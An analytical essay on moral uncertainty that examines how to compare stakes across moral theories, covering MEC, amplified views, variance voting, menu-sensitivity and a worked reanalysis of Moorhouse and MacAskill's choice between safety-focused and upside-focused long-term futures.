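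This can also go wrong with three theories. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. If each value is equally important on every theory, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring the decision-maker to have some belief that explains why a value counts for more on one theory than another. Without such a belief, her credences are irrational. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that she needs any belief about how the theories compare. Still, she can learn from Tarsney's proposal where to look for reasons, which she can't learn from any structural account.

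### A scale that belongs to no view

A *universal-scale account* measures every moral view on a scale that doesn't depend on any of them. In a version Ross suggested, the scale comes from facts about rational choice. Suppose we say that a hundred times as much is at stake in the choice between veal and a vegetable wrap on Peter Singer's view as on a traditional view. In Ross's version, this means that a rational person would order the wrap if her credence in Singer's view were above about 0.01.

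Hedden finds this circular, because people turn to MEC to find out what it is rational to do. He also considers a more modest use of the idea, in which someone with firm opinions about what to do in some uncertain cases works out the exchange rates those opinions imply and applies them to other cases. The philosopher Stefan Riedener has proved that suitable units exist if the person's opinions and the moral views satisfy certain axioms of decision theory. Hedden replies that he has almost no such opinions. An assembly might have plenty, but its members would probably disagree about them, because they would have to settle which view should prevail in some cases before they could calculate anything.

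Sepielli later proposed blame as the scale, so that two wrongs are equally serious if they deserve equal blame. But someone might think that nobody deserves blame, because nobody has free will, without thinking that murder is any less wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues defend a different version, based on an analogy with mass. They compare our world with one that is exactly like it except that everything has twice the mass. The ratios between masses are the same in both worlds, so the worlds differ only if each object has its own amount of mass, apart from its relations to other objects. They think each option likewise has its own amount of choiceworthiness. An exchange rate between two moral views is correct if it matches the amounts that options would have if one view were true and if the other were.

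This would answer the arbitrary unit argument, because a moral view would then include more than a ranking. But it requires the metaphysical claim that moral properties exist in definite quantities. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that a person who is unsure about this claim may still have some views that she can't compare.

### Where would the credences come from?

Their account allows for *amplified* views. One view is an amplified version of another if both rank the options alike and have the same ratios between differences in value, but every difference is larger on the amplified view.

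Suppose a woman believes that her friends' welfare matters more than that of strangers, say ten times as much, and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might have concluded that friendship adds no moral value, so her friends now matter only as much as strangers did, or that she should treat everyone as family, so strangers now matter as much as her friends did. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. Anyone certain of either view would make the same choices, but the stakes are ten times higher on kinship utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the difference is real partly because different feelings would be fitting. She might be disappointed to learn that Benthamite utilitarianism is true, but feel a new connection with strangers if she learned that kinship utilitarianism is true.

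The difference affects what she should do under MEC when she is uncertain. Suppose she has credence 0.2 in some form of utilitarianism and 0.8 in a view on which promises matter more. Breaking a promise would be better by 3 on Benthamite utilitarianism and worse by 2 on the other view. Under MEC she should keep it, because 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 is more than 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. But if the form of utilitarianism is kinship utilitarianism, breaking the promise is better by 30, and she should break it, because 0.2 × 30 = 6 is more than 1.6.

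If amplified views are possible, "utilitarianism" names an infinite family of theories. MacAskill and colleagues propose spreading our credence over the members of such families instead of looking for a single exchange rate. MEC can then use the average amplification. If the assembly divides its credence of 0.4 in the total view equally between the original version and one with three times the stakes, the average is 2, and Expansion wins by 78 to 77.

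The average is very sensitive to unlikely versions. If the assembly moves a hundredth of its credence in the total view from the original version to one amplified a thousandfold, the average rises from 1 to almost 11. The average is infinite if half of the credence goes to the original version, a quarter to one with twice the stakes, an eighth to one with four times the stakes, and so on, because each version adds another half to the sum. The proposal therefore works only if credence falls quickly enough as the stakes rise.

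So it matters how people should arrive at these credences. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the ordinary methods of moral philosophy, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical argument. They also suggest that people change their earlier beliefs as little as possible. If the woman became a utilitarian because utilitarianism is simpler, she should put most of her credence in the Benthamite version. If she became one because it seemed arbitrary that some people are her friends and others are strangers, she should favour the kinship version.

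Intuitions about ordinary cases offer little help here, because amplified versions of a view agree about every option and every lottery. The advice to change as little as possible is more useful, but it makes the exchange rate depend on a person's history. Two members of the assembly could have the same credence in utilitarianism, agree about what it implies in every situation, and still differ tenfold over how much is at stake. Some differences in stakes would be too extreme to take seriously. For example, MacAskill and colleagues reasonably reject a form of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does on utilitarianism. But the assembly's choice depends on whether the constant is 1 or 2, and it's hard to see how such methods could determine it that precisely.

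### Comparison without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed avoiding comparisons between theories by leaving theories out. Her decision-maker instead has credences about how choiceworthy each option is according to the correct moral theory, whatever that may be. For example, the decision-maker might have a credence of 0.5 that an option is worth 1 and 0.5 that it is worth −6. All the possible values are on one scale, so the decision-maker can average them.

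In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) accepts that the averaging works but asks how anyone could justify such credences. He imagines a man who can't decide whether to follow Singer or the philosopher W. D. Ross on eating fish. The man finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one mathematical function, and a manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing another. The man can now think about the two functions without thinking about the theories, but he still has no reason to believe that the functions use the same unit.

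Aboodi thinks that a woman he calls Inti is in a better position. Her own intuitions conflict. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible and rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, since she would miss a meal she craves. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish stays at −1, because missing the meal seems just as bad to her as before, but eating it falls to −6. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she should avoid it. The comparison is justified because she kept the same unit in mind throughout.

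The result still depends heavily on one number. If Inti had rated eating the fish at −2 instead of −6, its average would have been −0.5, and MEC would have recommended eating it. As Aboodi points out, she could also have thought of her two assumptions as theories and made the same comparison, so leaving theories out isn't what solves the problem.

Aboodi's diagnosis counts against MEC as a way of handling disagreement about the future. He says the problem typically arises when someone is uncertain because she trusts different experts or because her peers disagree. The assembly is in this situation, because its members took the total and average views from people who disagree with each other, rather than building both from one set of intuitions with a common unit in mind.

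In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls finding an exchange rate the "easy problem". She says no solution has become orthodox but sees reason for optimism. Her hard problem is how to compare interval-scale views with ordinal views such as stewardship, which only rank options and so have no differences to convert. She suggests representing a view by a set of numerical scales and treating anything they disagree on as indeterminate. An uncertain exchange rate could similarly be represented as a range. That would be more honest than picking a number, but it might not help the assembly much, because with a range from 1 to 2, each of the three futures comes first at some rate in that range.

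### The exchange rate as a moral judgement

Suppose the assembly deliberates carefully and fairly and agrees on credences of 0.4 and 0.6. The choice of a constant between 1 and 2 then determines which future is selected. Under MEC, a larger constant has the same effect as a higher credence, so setting the exchange rate is a judgement about how much each view matters.

Equalizing the stakes is also a judgement of this kind. It conflicts, for instance, with the view that more is at stake if animals count morally. Refusing to compare stakes leads to rules such as My Favourite Theory, which ignore stakes completely. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous on her view will find ignoring them no more acceptable than equalizing them.

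MacAskill and colleagues could reply that if options have definite amounts of choiceworthiness, there is a correct exchange rate between moral views, and using it is no more biased than using the correct mass of an object. That may be true, but the members of the assembly have no way to measure that rate. A supporter of the total view, who thinks that billions of additional lives matter enormously, will probably argue for a higher constant than a supporter of the average view would accept, for much the same reasons that they disagree about which future to choose.

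## Does variance voting give every view an equal say?

Even if the assembly can't discover the true exchange rate between two moral views, it could adopt one that treats both views fairly. Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which gives every view the same *range* of value between its best and worst available options in each decision.

In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objected that the principle makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available, and that it can lead people into dominated courses of action. He also found it arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about comparing people's preferences. Other schemes are just as symmetrical as the seemingly fair one of giving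 everyone's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that the choice of scheme is not arbitrary, because some schemes come closer than others to giving equally credible views equal influence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they imagine a woman with credence 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying. On her utilitarianism, nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If we scale the two views to the same range over all the decisions she could face, the difference between lying and telling the truth covers the whole absolutist range, while saving her family covers a tiny part of the utilitarian range. She must then tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban is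 only one in a hundred million.

The case is a good objection to equalizing ranges across all decisions, but not to Lockhart's own version. If she can only lie or tell the truth, those options are one full range apart on each view, so the option favored by the view with more credence is chosen.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Variance voting* equalizes how widely each view's numbers spread:

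1. Take the mean of each view's numbers over all the options.
2. Square every option's distance from that mean. The average of the squares is the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation.
3. Divide the view's numbers by its standard deviation, so that its variance becomes 1. A view that is indifferent between all the options has a standard deviation of zero, and its numbers stay as they are.
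4. Apply MEC to the new numbers.

Suppose there are ten options. View 1, with credence 0.4, gives option X a 1 and the other nine a 0. View 2, with credence 0.6, gives a 1 to five options, including Y but not X, and a 0 to the rest. The mean on View 1 is 0.1, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 and its standard deviation is 0.3. On View 2, every option lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Variance voting divides each view's scores by their standard deviation and weights them by credence, so X gets 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or 1.33, and Y gets 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.20. X wins, although View 2 has more credence and Y would have won by 0.6 to 0.4 if the views had been scaled to equal ranges.

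The extra weight on X isn't obviously unfair, because it makes up for the many choices in which View 1 has no influence. Ten options allow 45 different choices between two of them. View 1 ranks the two options equally in 36 of these, and View 2 does so in only 20.

The compensation grows as a view becomes more selective. If a view gives a 1 to a fraction f of the options and a 0 to the others, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). A unit of credence then carries a weight of 2 when the view approves of half the options, 3.3 when it approves of a tenth, and about 10 when it approves of a hundredth. A view that condemns one option in a hundred has the same weight as one that approves of only one in a hundred. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want this symmetry, so they reject equalizing the distance between the mean and the best option. That method would give the condemning view here 99 times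 the weight of the approving one.

### Why variance?

Their first argument is geometrical. With two options, A and B, we can plot each view as a point, with its scores for A and B as coordinates. Views that score A and B equally lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice. A view's distance from that line is therefore a natural measure of its influence. A view that scores the options −4 and 1 lies five times as far from the line as one that scores them 3 and 4. For any finite number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so views at equal distances have equal variance.

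The argument depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the gaps option by option instead of using straight-line distance, the same reasoning leads to equalizing the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest gap, it leads to equalizing ranges, as Lockhart did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance partly because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously correct and that the argument can't establish variance voting by itself.

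The other argument adapts the idea of *voting power*, the chance that one vote decides an election when all patterns of other votes are equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is distributed among the views, and we add a little credence to one of them. This can change the choice from option B to option A only if the two were almost tied. The more strongly the view favours A over B, the larger the lead for B that the added credence can overcome, so the chance of changing the result is proportional to the difference between A and B on that view.

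If an equal say means an equal chance of changing the result, we should give every view the same average difference in value between two options drawn at random. But a larger difference also means a larger gain, by that view's standards, from changing the result. Multiplying the chance by the gain therefore gives the square of the difference. The average squared difference between two random options is exactly twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances. MacAskill and colleagues find this argument more compelling than the geometrical one.

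The argument that variance voting gives every view an equal say needs strong assumptions about ignorance. Every option must be equally likely to come out on top, and the chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are available. Even then, the equality holds in expectation, before anyone knows the credences or the decisions to come. The assembly already knows its credences and may face only one choice of this size. If so, no later decisions can make up for View 2's loss when X won.

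Sepielli also doubted that fairness is relevant, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree when there is a fact about how much is at stake on each view, but reply that when there isn't, the decision-maker still needs some way to avoid bias.

### Ten copies of X

If we now add ten copies of X, which might differ from it only in the colour of the paper the plan is printed on, View 1 gives a 1 to eleven of the twenty options, and its standard deviation rises to about 0.50. View 2 still gives a 1 to five, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.43. X now scores 0.80 and Y scores 1.39, so Y wins, even though nobody's moral beliefs have changed and the copies add no new course of action.

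MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge the problem and answer it with a *measure*, which assigns each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. When an option splits into several versions, they share its size. If each of the original ten options has a size of 0.1, X and its copies share X's 0.1, so View 1's standard deviation returns to 0.3 and X wins again.

Once we have the measure, it deals with copies, but it also affects the result when there are none. Suppose X has measure m among the original ten options and the other nine share the rest equally. X wins if m is below about 0.127, and Y wins if it is above. To choose between them, the assembly would need to know whether X takes up a tenth or a seventh of the space of options, and neither View 1 nor View 2 implies anything about that.

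Whether two options are copies can itself be a moral question. Someone who cares only about whether the Earth stays wild may see a thousand versions of Expansion as one option, while someone who counts lives sees a thousand different ones.

### The options at hand or every possible option

*Narrow* normalization equalizes variance over the options in the current decision. *Broad* normalization equalizes it once, over all the options the decision-maker might ever face. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both the article and the book on moral uncertainty, but the article favors broad normalization and the book tentatively favors narrow.

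The article shows that narrow methods can go round in circles. Suppose three views score options A, B and C as follows.

| View | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method chooses the one favored by the larger share of credence. It chooses B over A by 0.7 to 0.3, C over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A over C by 0.6 to 0.4. Normalizing once over all three options, with equal measures, always ranks C first, B second and A last.

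An option that nobody would choose can also change a close verdict. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) showed this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, an early attempt to apply such rules to artificial agents. In their simulated trolley problems, an agent can let a runaway trolley kill several people or switch it onto a track where it kills fewer. They compared variance voting with "Nash voting", in which each view casts the votes that serve it best given how the others vote. Adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people often changed the verdict under variance voting from switching the trolley to doing nothing, although doomsday itself was never selected. Nash voting was unaffected in this example.

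In a made-up example, utilitarianism has credence 0.9 and scores doing nothing at −5 and switching at −1, while a deontological view has credence 0.1 and scores them at 0 and −1. With only these two options, variance voting follows the view with more credence, so the agent switches. Adding a third option, doomsday, at −100 for the utilitarian and −2 for the deontologist, raises the utilitarian standard deviation to about 46. The utilitarian advantage of switching shrinks to 0.9 × 4 ÷ 46, or about 0.08. The deontological advantage of doing nothing is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.12, so the agent lets the five people die. Scaling both views to equal ranges instead would give the same reversal.

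MacAskill and colleagues accept that narrow methods are sensitive to the menu, and say that someone could reasonably prefer a broad method for this reason. They doubt that cyclical choices expose a person to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave her worse off. Economists also worry that menu-sensitive voting rules reward voters who misreport their preferences, but moral theories can't do this because they are not agents. That is a good reply for one person thinking alone, but in an assembly somebody draws up the list of options, and a member who wants the agent in the last example to do nothing can get her way by adding doomsday to the list.

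Broad normalization removes this opportunity, because doomsday counts whether or not it is an available option. But it needs a measure over every possible option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the credences she would have about her options before any evidence. If she used her current credences instead, the exchange rate would shift whenever she learned something. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the prior is just a fact about her psychology or is constrained by reason. If it is only psychological, two people with identical moral beliefs may have to choose differently because their priors differ.

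The measure also determines whether variance voting does better than equal ranges in the case of the murderer at the door. Suppose the lie would save four people and half of all possible options violate the ban on lying, which makes the absolutist view's weight as small as it can be. Telling the truth scores 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. Lying scores 0.99 × 4 ÷ s, where s is the utilitarian standard deviation in lives, and this is higher only if s is below 198. Options at the utilitarian extremes, ten billion lives from the mean, would by themselves push s above 198 if they had more than about four parts in ten quadrillion of the measure. So unless extreme options have almost no measure, variance voting gives the result that its proponents called incredible.

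An unbounded view, such as the total view, may have no finite variance to equalize. MacAskill and colleagues note that the variance is finite if extreme options become rare quickly enough. For instance, if the possible values double at each step, the measure of options with that value has to fall by more than a factor of four each time.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognize that nobody could list all possible options and their sizes. They answer that they are offering a criterion for the correct thing to do, and that which rule people should try to follow is a separate question. MacAskill and colleagues prefer narrow normalization largely because people can use it.

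### Equalizing something else

A planner could avoid normalization by ranking the views. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders place some moral theories above others, so that any gain on a higher theory takes priority over gains on a lower one. This requires no exchange rate between levels, but a lower theory can only break ties. Conflicts between theories on the same level still have to be settled by another method.

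In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) keeps normalization but gives each view the same total number of points to distribute over the options. He compares this to cumulative voting, where every voter has several votes and may put them all on one candidate. If a view's original scores are c₁, c₂ and so on, and the fixed total is s, the first option gets s × c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + …).

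Leicht argues that giving each view the same number of points to divide between the options combines equal say with sensitivity to stakes. He compares a world of a trillion people at a well-being of 100 with a world of a hundred people at 101. If each view has 100 points, the total view gives more than 99.99 of them to the larger world, while the average view gives 50.25 to the smaller world and 49.75 to the larger. Much more is at stake on the total view, so it has much more influence on the choice.

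However, the method needs a zero point, which an interval-scale view doesn't have. If we measure average well-being from 99 instead of from 0, the scores of 101 and 100 become 2 and 1. The average view then divides its points 66.7 to 33.3, and the gap grows from half a point to 33 points. Leicht thinks purely interval-scale views are rare, because most views that give magnitudes also give some information about zero points or ratios.

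He admits that his method limits how much influence a view with enormous stakes can have. To compensate, he would let a person's credences differ between kinds of decision, so that someone might have more credence in consequentialism for decisions about large populations than for everyday choices. *Accounting for Context* (2026) also lets credences in its two theories, deontology and utilitarianism, depend on circumstances. But if credences vary, giving views an equal say for equal credence no longer determines how much influence each has overall, because that depends on which decisions come up.

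The next table applies several methods to the ten-option example, before and after the arrival of the ten copies.

| What the method equalizes | X and Y, ten options | X and Y, with copies of X |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Variance | 1.33 and 1.20 | 0.80 and 1.39 |
| Average difference between two random options | 2.22 and 1.20 | 0.81 and 1.60 |
| Distance from mean to best option | 0.44 and 1.20 | 0.89 and 0.80 |
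| Sum of scores | 0.40 and 0.12 | 0.04 and 0.12 |

Only equal ranges give the same winner both times. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, proves the general point in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He writes that their joint search failed in a certain sense, because they found no normalization that was clearly better than the others in every way. He was surprised that equal ranges, the crudest method, had the best formal properties. He finds it most appealing to equalize the distance from the mean to the best option, because he sees an agent's job as getting from a random result to the best one.

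Armstrong worries most that irrelevant details can change a view's weight. Suppose an agent will learn which of two equally likely situations it is in before it acts, and only the first situation matters on View 1. If we split that situation into two equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of some ink, a policy can prescribe one act for red ink and another for blue. Over all such policies, good and bad acts partly cancel out, which halves View 1's variance. Variance voting therefore multiplies View 1's weight by about 1.4, even though the ink doesn't matter on any view. The range stays the same, because the best policy still prescribes the best act for both colours and the worst policy the worst. But equalising ranges ignores everything between the extremes, which is why it gave the ban on lying so much weight in the case of the woman at the door.

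## How far does the choice of scale change which future wins?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply several scales to a single choice about the long-term future. They mainly argue that, on most plausible moral views, it would be very hard to reach a future close to the best one possible. They also ask how someone should choose if she divides her credence between three kinds of utilitarianism.

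On the *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good or bad a future can be. On the *doubly bounded* view, there is a limit in both directions. The *upper-bounded* view has the same upper limit as the doubly bounded view but no lower limit. Each view has a credence of one third.

| Future | Unbounded | Doubly bounded | Upper-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
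| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, and the Earth is a natural paradise. The value of 0.8 means that getting common-sense utopia for certain is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future, because it would use only a tiny fraction of the resources people could eventually reach. The figures 0.0001 and −10,000 stand in for a very small number and a very large negative one.

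The person has two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. (Moorhouse and MacAskill call the extremes "eutopia" and "dystopia" at this point. The calculations below treat them as the best and worst feasible futures.)

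| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Doubly bounded | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Upper-bounded | 0.77 | −999.30 |

The unbounded view favours the upside-focused option, while the two bounded views, which together have two-thirds of the credence, favour the safety-focused one. MEC needs an exchange rate to combine the three columns.

### Lining up the three views

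On every view, extinction is scored 0 and the best feasible future 1. If the difference in value between them is equally large on all three views, MEC can average the scores directly. The safety-focused option then scores 0.53 and the upside-focused option −333, which is far worse than extinction. Nearly all of that loss comes from the −10,000 on the upper-bounded view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale arbitrary, since 0 and 1 were chosen only for convenience in writing down each view.

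We could instead equalize the gap between the worst and best feasible futures by dividing the numbers by 2 on the unbounded and doubly bounded views, and by 10,001 on the upper-bounded view. The worst future then counts for about −1 on the upper-bounded view, and the upside-focused option wins by 0.17 to 0.14.

The remaining method applies a common-ground account to the views in pairs. The unbounded and upper-bounded views agree about every choice that involves only bad things, so it seems natural to treat suffering as equally bad on both. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by imagining versions of the upper-bounded view with lower and lower ceilings. These versions approach strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, and ordinary and negative utilitarians plausibly agree about how bad suffering is. The two bounded views agree about every choice between futures better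 than extinction, so they can share a unit for good things.

If we keep the doubly bounded view's unit, the upper-bounded view stays the same, but we have to multiply the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000 so that its worst future is also worth −10,000. The unbounded view's best future is then worth 10,000, compared with 1 on each of the bounded views, and the upside-focused option wins by about 1,667 to 167.

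The totals in the next table are calculated from the values and probabilities above and are not Moorhouse and MacAskill's own figures. Extinction is worth 0 in every row, and totals can be compared only within a row. The upside-focused option wins when credence in the unbounded view exceeds the figure in the last column, assuming the two bounded views split the remaining credence equally.

| What the scale equalizes | Safety | Upside | Credence in the unbounded view needed for upside to win |
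|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 99.9% |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Variance, four futures equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 | 22% |
| Shared judgements, pair by pair | 167 | 1,667 | 8% |

The required credence runs from 8% to 99.9% depending on the scale, so changing the scale can affect the result more than even a near-total change in a person's ethical views. The value of common-sense utopia varies as widely. When the gap between extinction and the best future is equal on all views, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. On the pairwise scale, it is only as good as a 0.03% chance.

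In the later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse acknowledged a "missing mood" in measuring futures as fractions of the best one. The joy and freedom in a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best would still be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far, even though the fraction might make that future sound barren. On the pairwise scale, common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others.

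On the pairwise scale, making the worst feasible future worse can help the upside-focused option, even though only that option risks that future and the change ought to help the safety-focused one. If the worst future were worth −100,000 on the upper-bounded view instead of −10,000, the upside-focused option's lead would grow from about 1,500 to about 15,000. This happens because the two views must agree about bad things, so the worst future also becomes ten times worse on the unbounded view. Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulated that the best future is as good on the unbounded view as the worst is bad, so its value grows tenfold too.

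A different stipulation could reverse the result. On the combined pairwise scale, the worst feasible future is about twice as bad as the best is good. In a footnote elsewhere in the same series, MacAskill tentatively estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the same ratio held between the worst and best feasible futures, the upside-focused option would win at 4 but lose at 10, with the switch at about 6.5.

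### Variance and the prior

Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance voting more plausible than any scale tied to two particular outcomes. Under the prior over outcomes that they assume, the safety-focused option comes out only slightly ahead of the other option.

That order depends on the prior. If each of the four futures has a probability of 25%, the standard deviations are about 0.71 on the unbounded view, 0.79 on the doubly bounded view and 4,330 on the upper-bounded view, and the upside-focused option wins, as the table shows. If the worst future instead has a probability of 1% and the others 33% each, the upper-bounded view's standard deviation falls to about 995. The loss from a 10% risk of the worst future on that view then counts for more than four times as much, and the safety-focused option wins by 0.59 to 0.51. If the other three futures remain equally likely, the winner changes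 when the worst future's probability is about 1.8%.

A prior that gives the best future a probability of 25% or 33% is artificial, because the best feasible future is defined as a one-in-ten-thousand outcome. If both extremes are very rare, the safety-focused option wins when the worst future is more than about thirty times less probable than the best. It is strange for the choice to depend on this ratio, because changing the prior doesn't alter each option's stated chance of ending in dystopia. It changes only how much the upper-bounded view's verdict on those chances counts.

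### News about the size of the universe

Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this discovery to argue against every scale that depends on the best or worst feasible future. On the unbounded view, a universe with a billion times the resources has a best future about a billion times as good. If the scale still assigns that future a value of 1, the value of everything of a known size falls to a billionth of what it was.

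Suppose a woman can fund a project that would create one more society like common-sense utopia. The project is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and, say, 0.1 on each bounded view. She then learns that the universe is larger than she imagined. The project is still worth 0.1 on the bounded views, but now only a ten-trillionth on the unbounded view. She has learned nothing new about the project, and her credences in the three views haven't changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd that this discovery should make the unbounded view irrelevant to her decision.

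Someone who cares about equal say could answer that the unbounded view has lost influence over small decisions but gained enough to make up for it over possible decisions where, on that view, a billion times as much is at stake. This reply is fair only if such decisions ever arise.

A pairwise scale avoids the problem because the views agree about amounts of suffering or happiness of a known size. Variance voting also avoids it if the prior is fixed before anyone learns any astronomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that, under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should have more influence on the choice, at least when all the options are better than extinction. If so, a person who is uncertain between these views should also think that common-sense utopia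 falls far short of the best feasible future.

That conclusion holds only for some priors. When all four futures are equally likely, the gap is 1.41 on the unbounded view and 1.27 on the doubly bounded view. When the worst future has a 1% probability and the others 33% each, the gap is 2.05 on the unbounded view and 2.18 on the doubly bounded view.

The same question came up in a discussion of priorities. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username) summarized the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Carl Shulman replied that if the value of the future is a product of many factors and people will get most of them wrong, even a successful improvement leaves the future far below its best. He thought there was more to gain from preventing catastrophes in worlds that would otherwise go right without much help.

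MacAskill accepted this argument for worlds in which people come to hold the best moral views and act on them. He rejected it where a good future is easy to reach only because value is bounded. There, the argument depends on comparing the stakes on different moral views, and he said it would be "a big mistake" to treat the distance from 0 to 100% as equal on all of them. This is a reasonable objection to one scale, but it leaves open which of the others to use.

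### Worlds much larger than ours

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a counterargument to their own conclusion in a footnote, citing an online essay by Larks. If we didn't yet know what the world is like, then for all we knew it might offer ways to create far more value than anyone could create in our universe, perhaps infinitely more. On an unbounded view, nearly everything at stake lies in those larger worlds, so someone who wanted to promote unbounded value would gladly give up influence in smaller worlds for more influence in the larger ones. On this argument, unbounded views should have very little influence over what we do here.

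The argument is especially awkward for variance voting. A prior that ignores astronomy has to give some probability to universes of very different sizes. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to a universe where, on the unbounded view, the best future is a million times as good as in ours and the worst is a million times as bad. The worst is also a million times as bad on the upper-bounded view. Within each universe, the four futures are equally likely. The unbounded view's standard deviation then rises from about 0.71 to about 71,000, and the upper-bounded view's rises to about 500 million. As a result, neither view has any noticeable effect on the choice in a universe of our size. The outcome depends almost entirely on the doubly bounded view, and the safety-focused option wins by 0.33 to 0.25.

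So a fixed prior keeps news about cosmology from affecting variance voting, but it can also remove the influence that Moorhouse and MacAskill expected unbounded views to have. The large-worlds argument at least avoids the result they found absurd. If unbounded views get most of their influence in large worlds, learning that the universe is a billion times larger should give them more influence, not less.

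But there are good reasons to resist this argument. If infinite value is possible in some worlds, the imagined exchange might leave unbounded views with no influence in any finite world, however large. We also don't know that infinite value is out of reach in our world. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a civilization might devote its resources to raising the probability of producing infinite value, and that possibility could justify giving an unbounded view some influence here. Also, no one ever made the exchange. A person who thinks that a trillion happy lives matter a great deal has no obvious reason to discount them because there might have been a universe with room for many more.

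### Wider moral disagreement

The three views share a theory about what makes lives go well, and they rank the four futures in the same order. Only the scale differs between the calculations, yet changing it can reverse the choice, which is strong evidence that the scale matters. But the example can't show whether unbounded views should have more influence among all the moral views that people hold.

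In every column of the table, "best feasible future" refers to the same future, but views that disagree more widely would have different best futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which exist in a state of bliss without autonomy or growth. That future could be close to the best possible if only conscious experience matters, but it might be worth almost nothing if knowledge and friendship matter too. They also note that, from some environmentalist perspectives, settling other star systems might be a catastrophe. Across such views, a scale that equalizes the distance from extinction to the best future would match the value of one future on one view to the value of a different future on another.

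The results can change when views rank the futures differently. We can test this by adding a fourth, environmentalist view, with the same credence as the others, on which common-sense utopia is worth 1, extinction 0, the worst future −1 and a best future spread across the galaxies −0.5. If we equalize the gap between each view's highest and lowest values, the safety-focused option now wins by 0.21 to 0.07. On the pairwise scale, there is no shared judgement from which to derive the new view's unit. If we assign it the same unit as the doubly bounded view, the upside-focused option still wins by about 1,250 to 126, and the low value the new view gives to spreading across the galaxies makes almost no difference.

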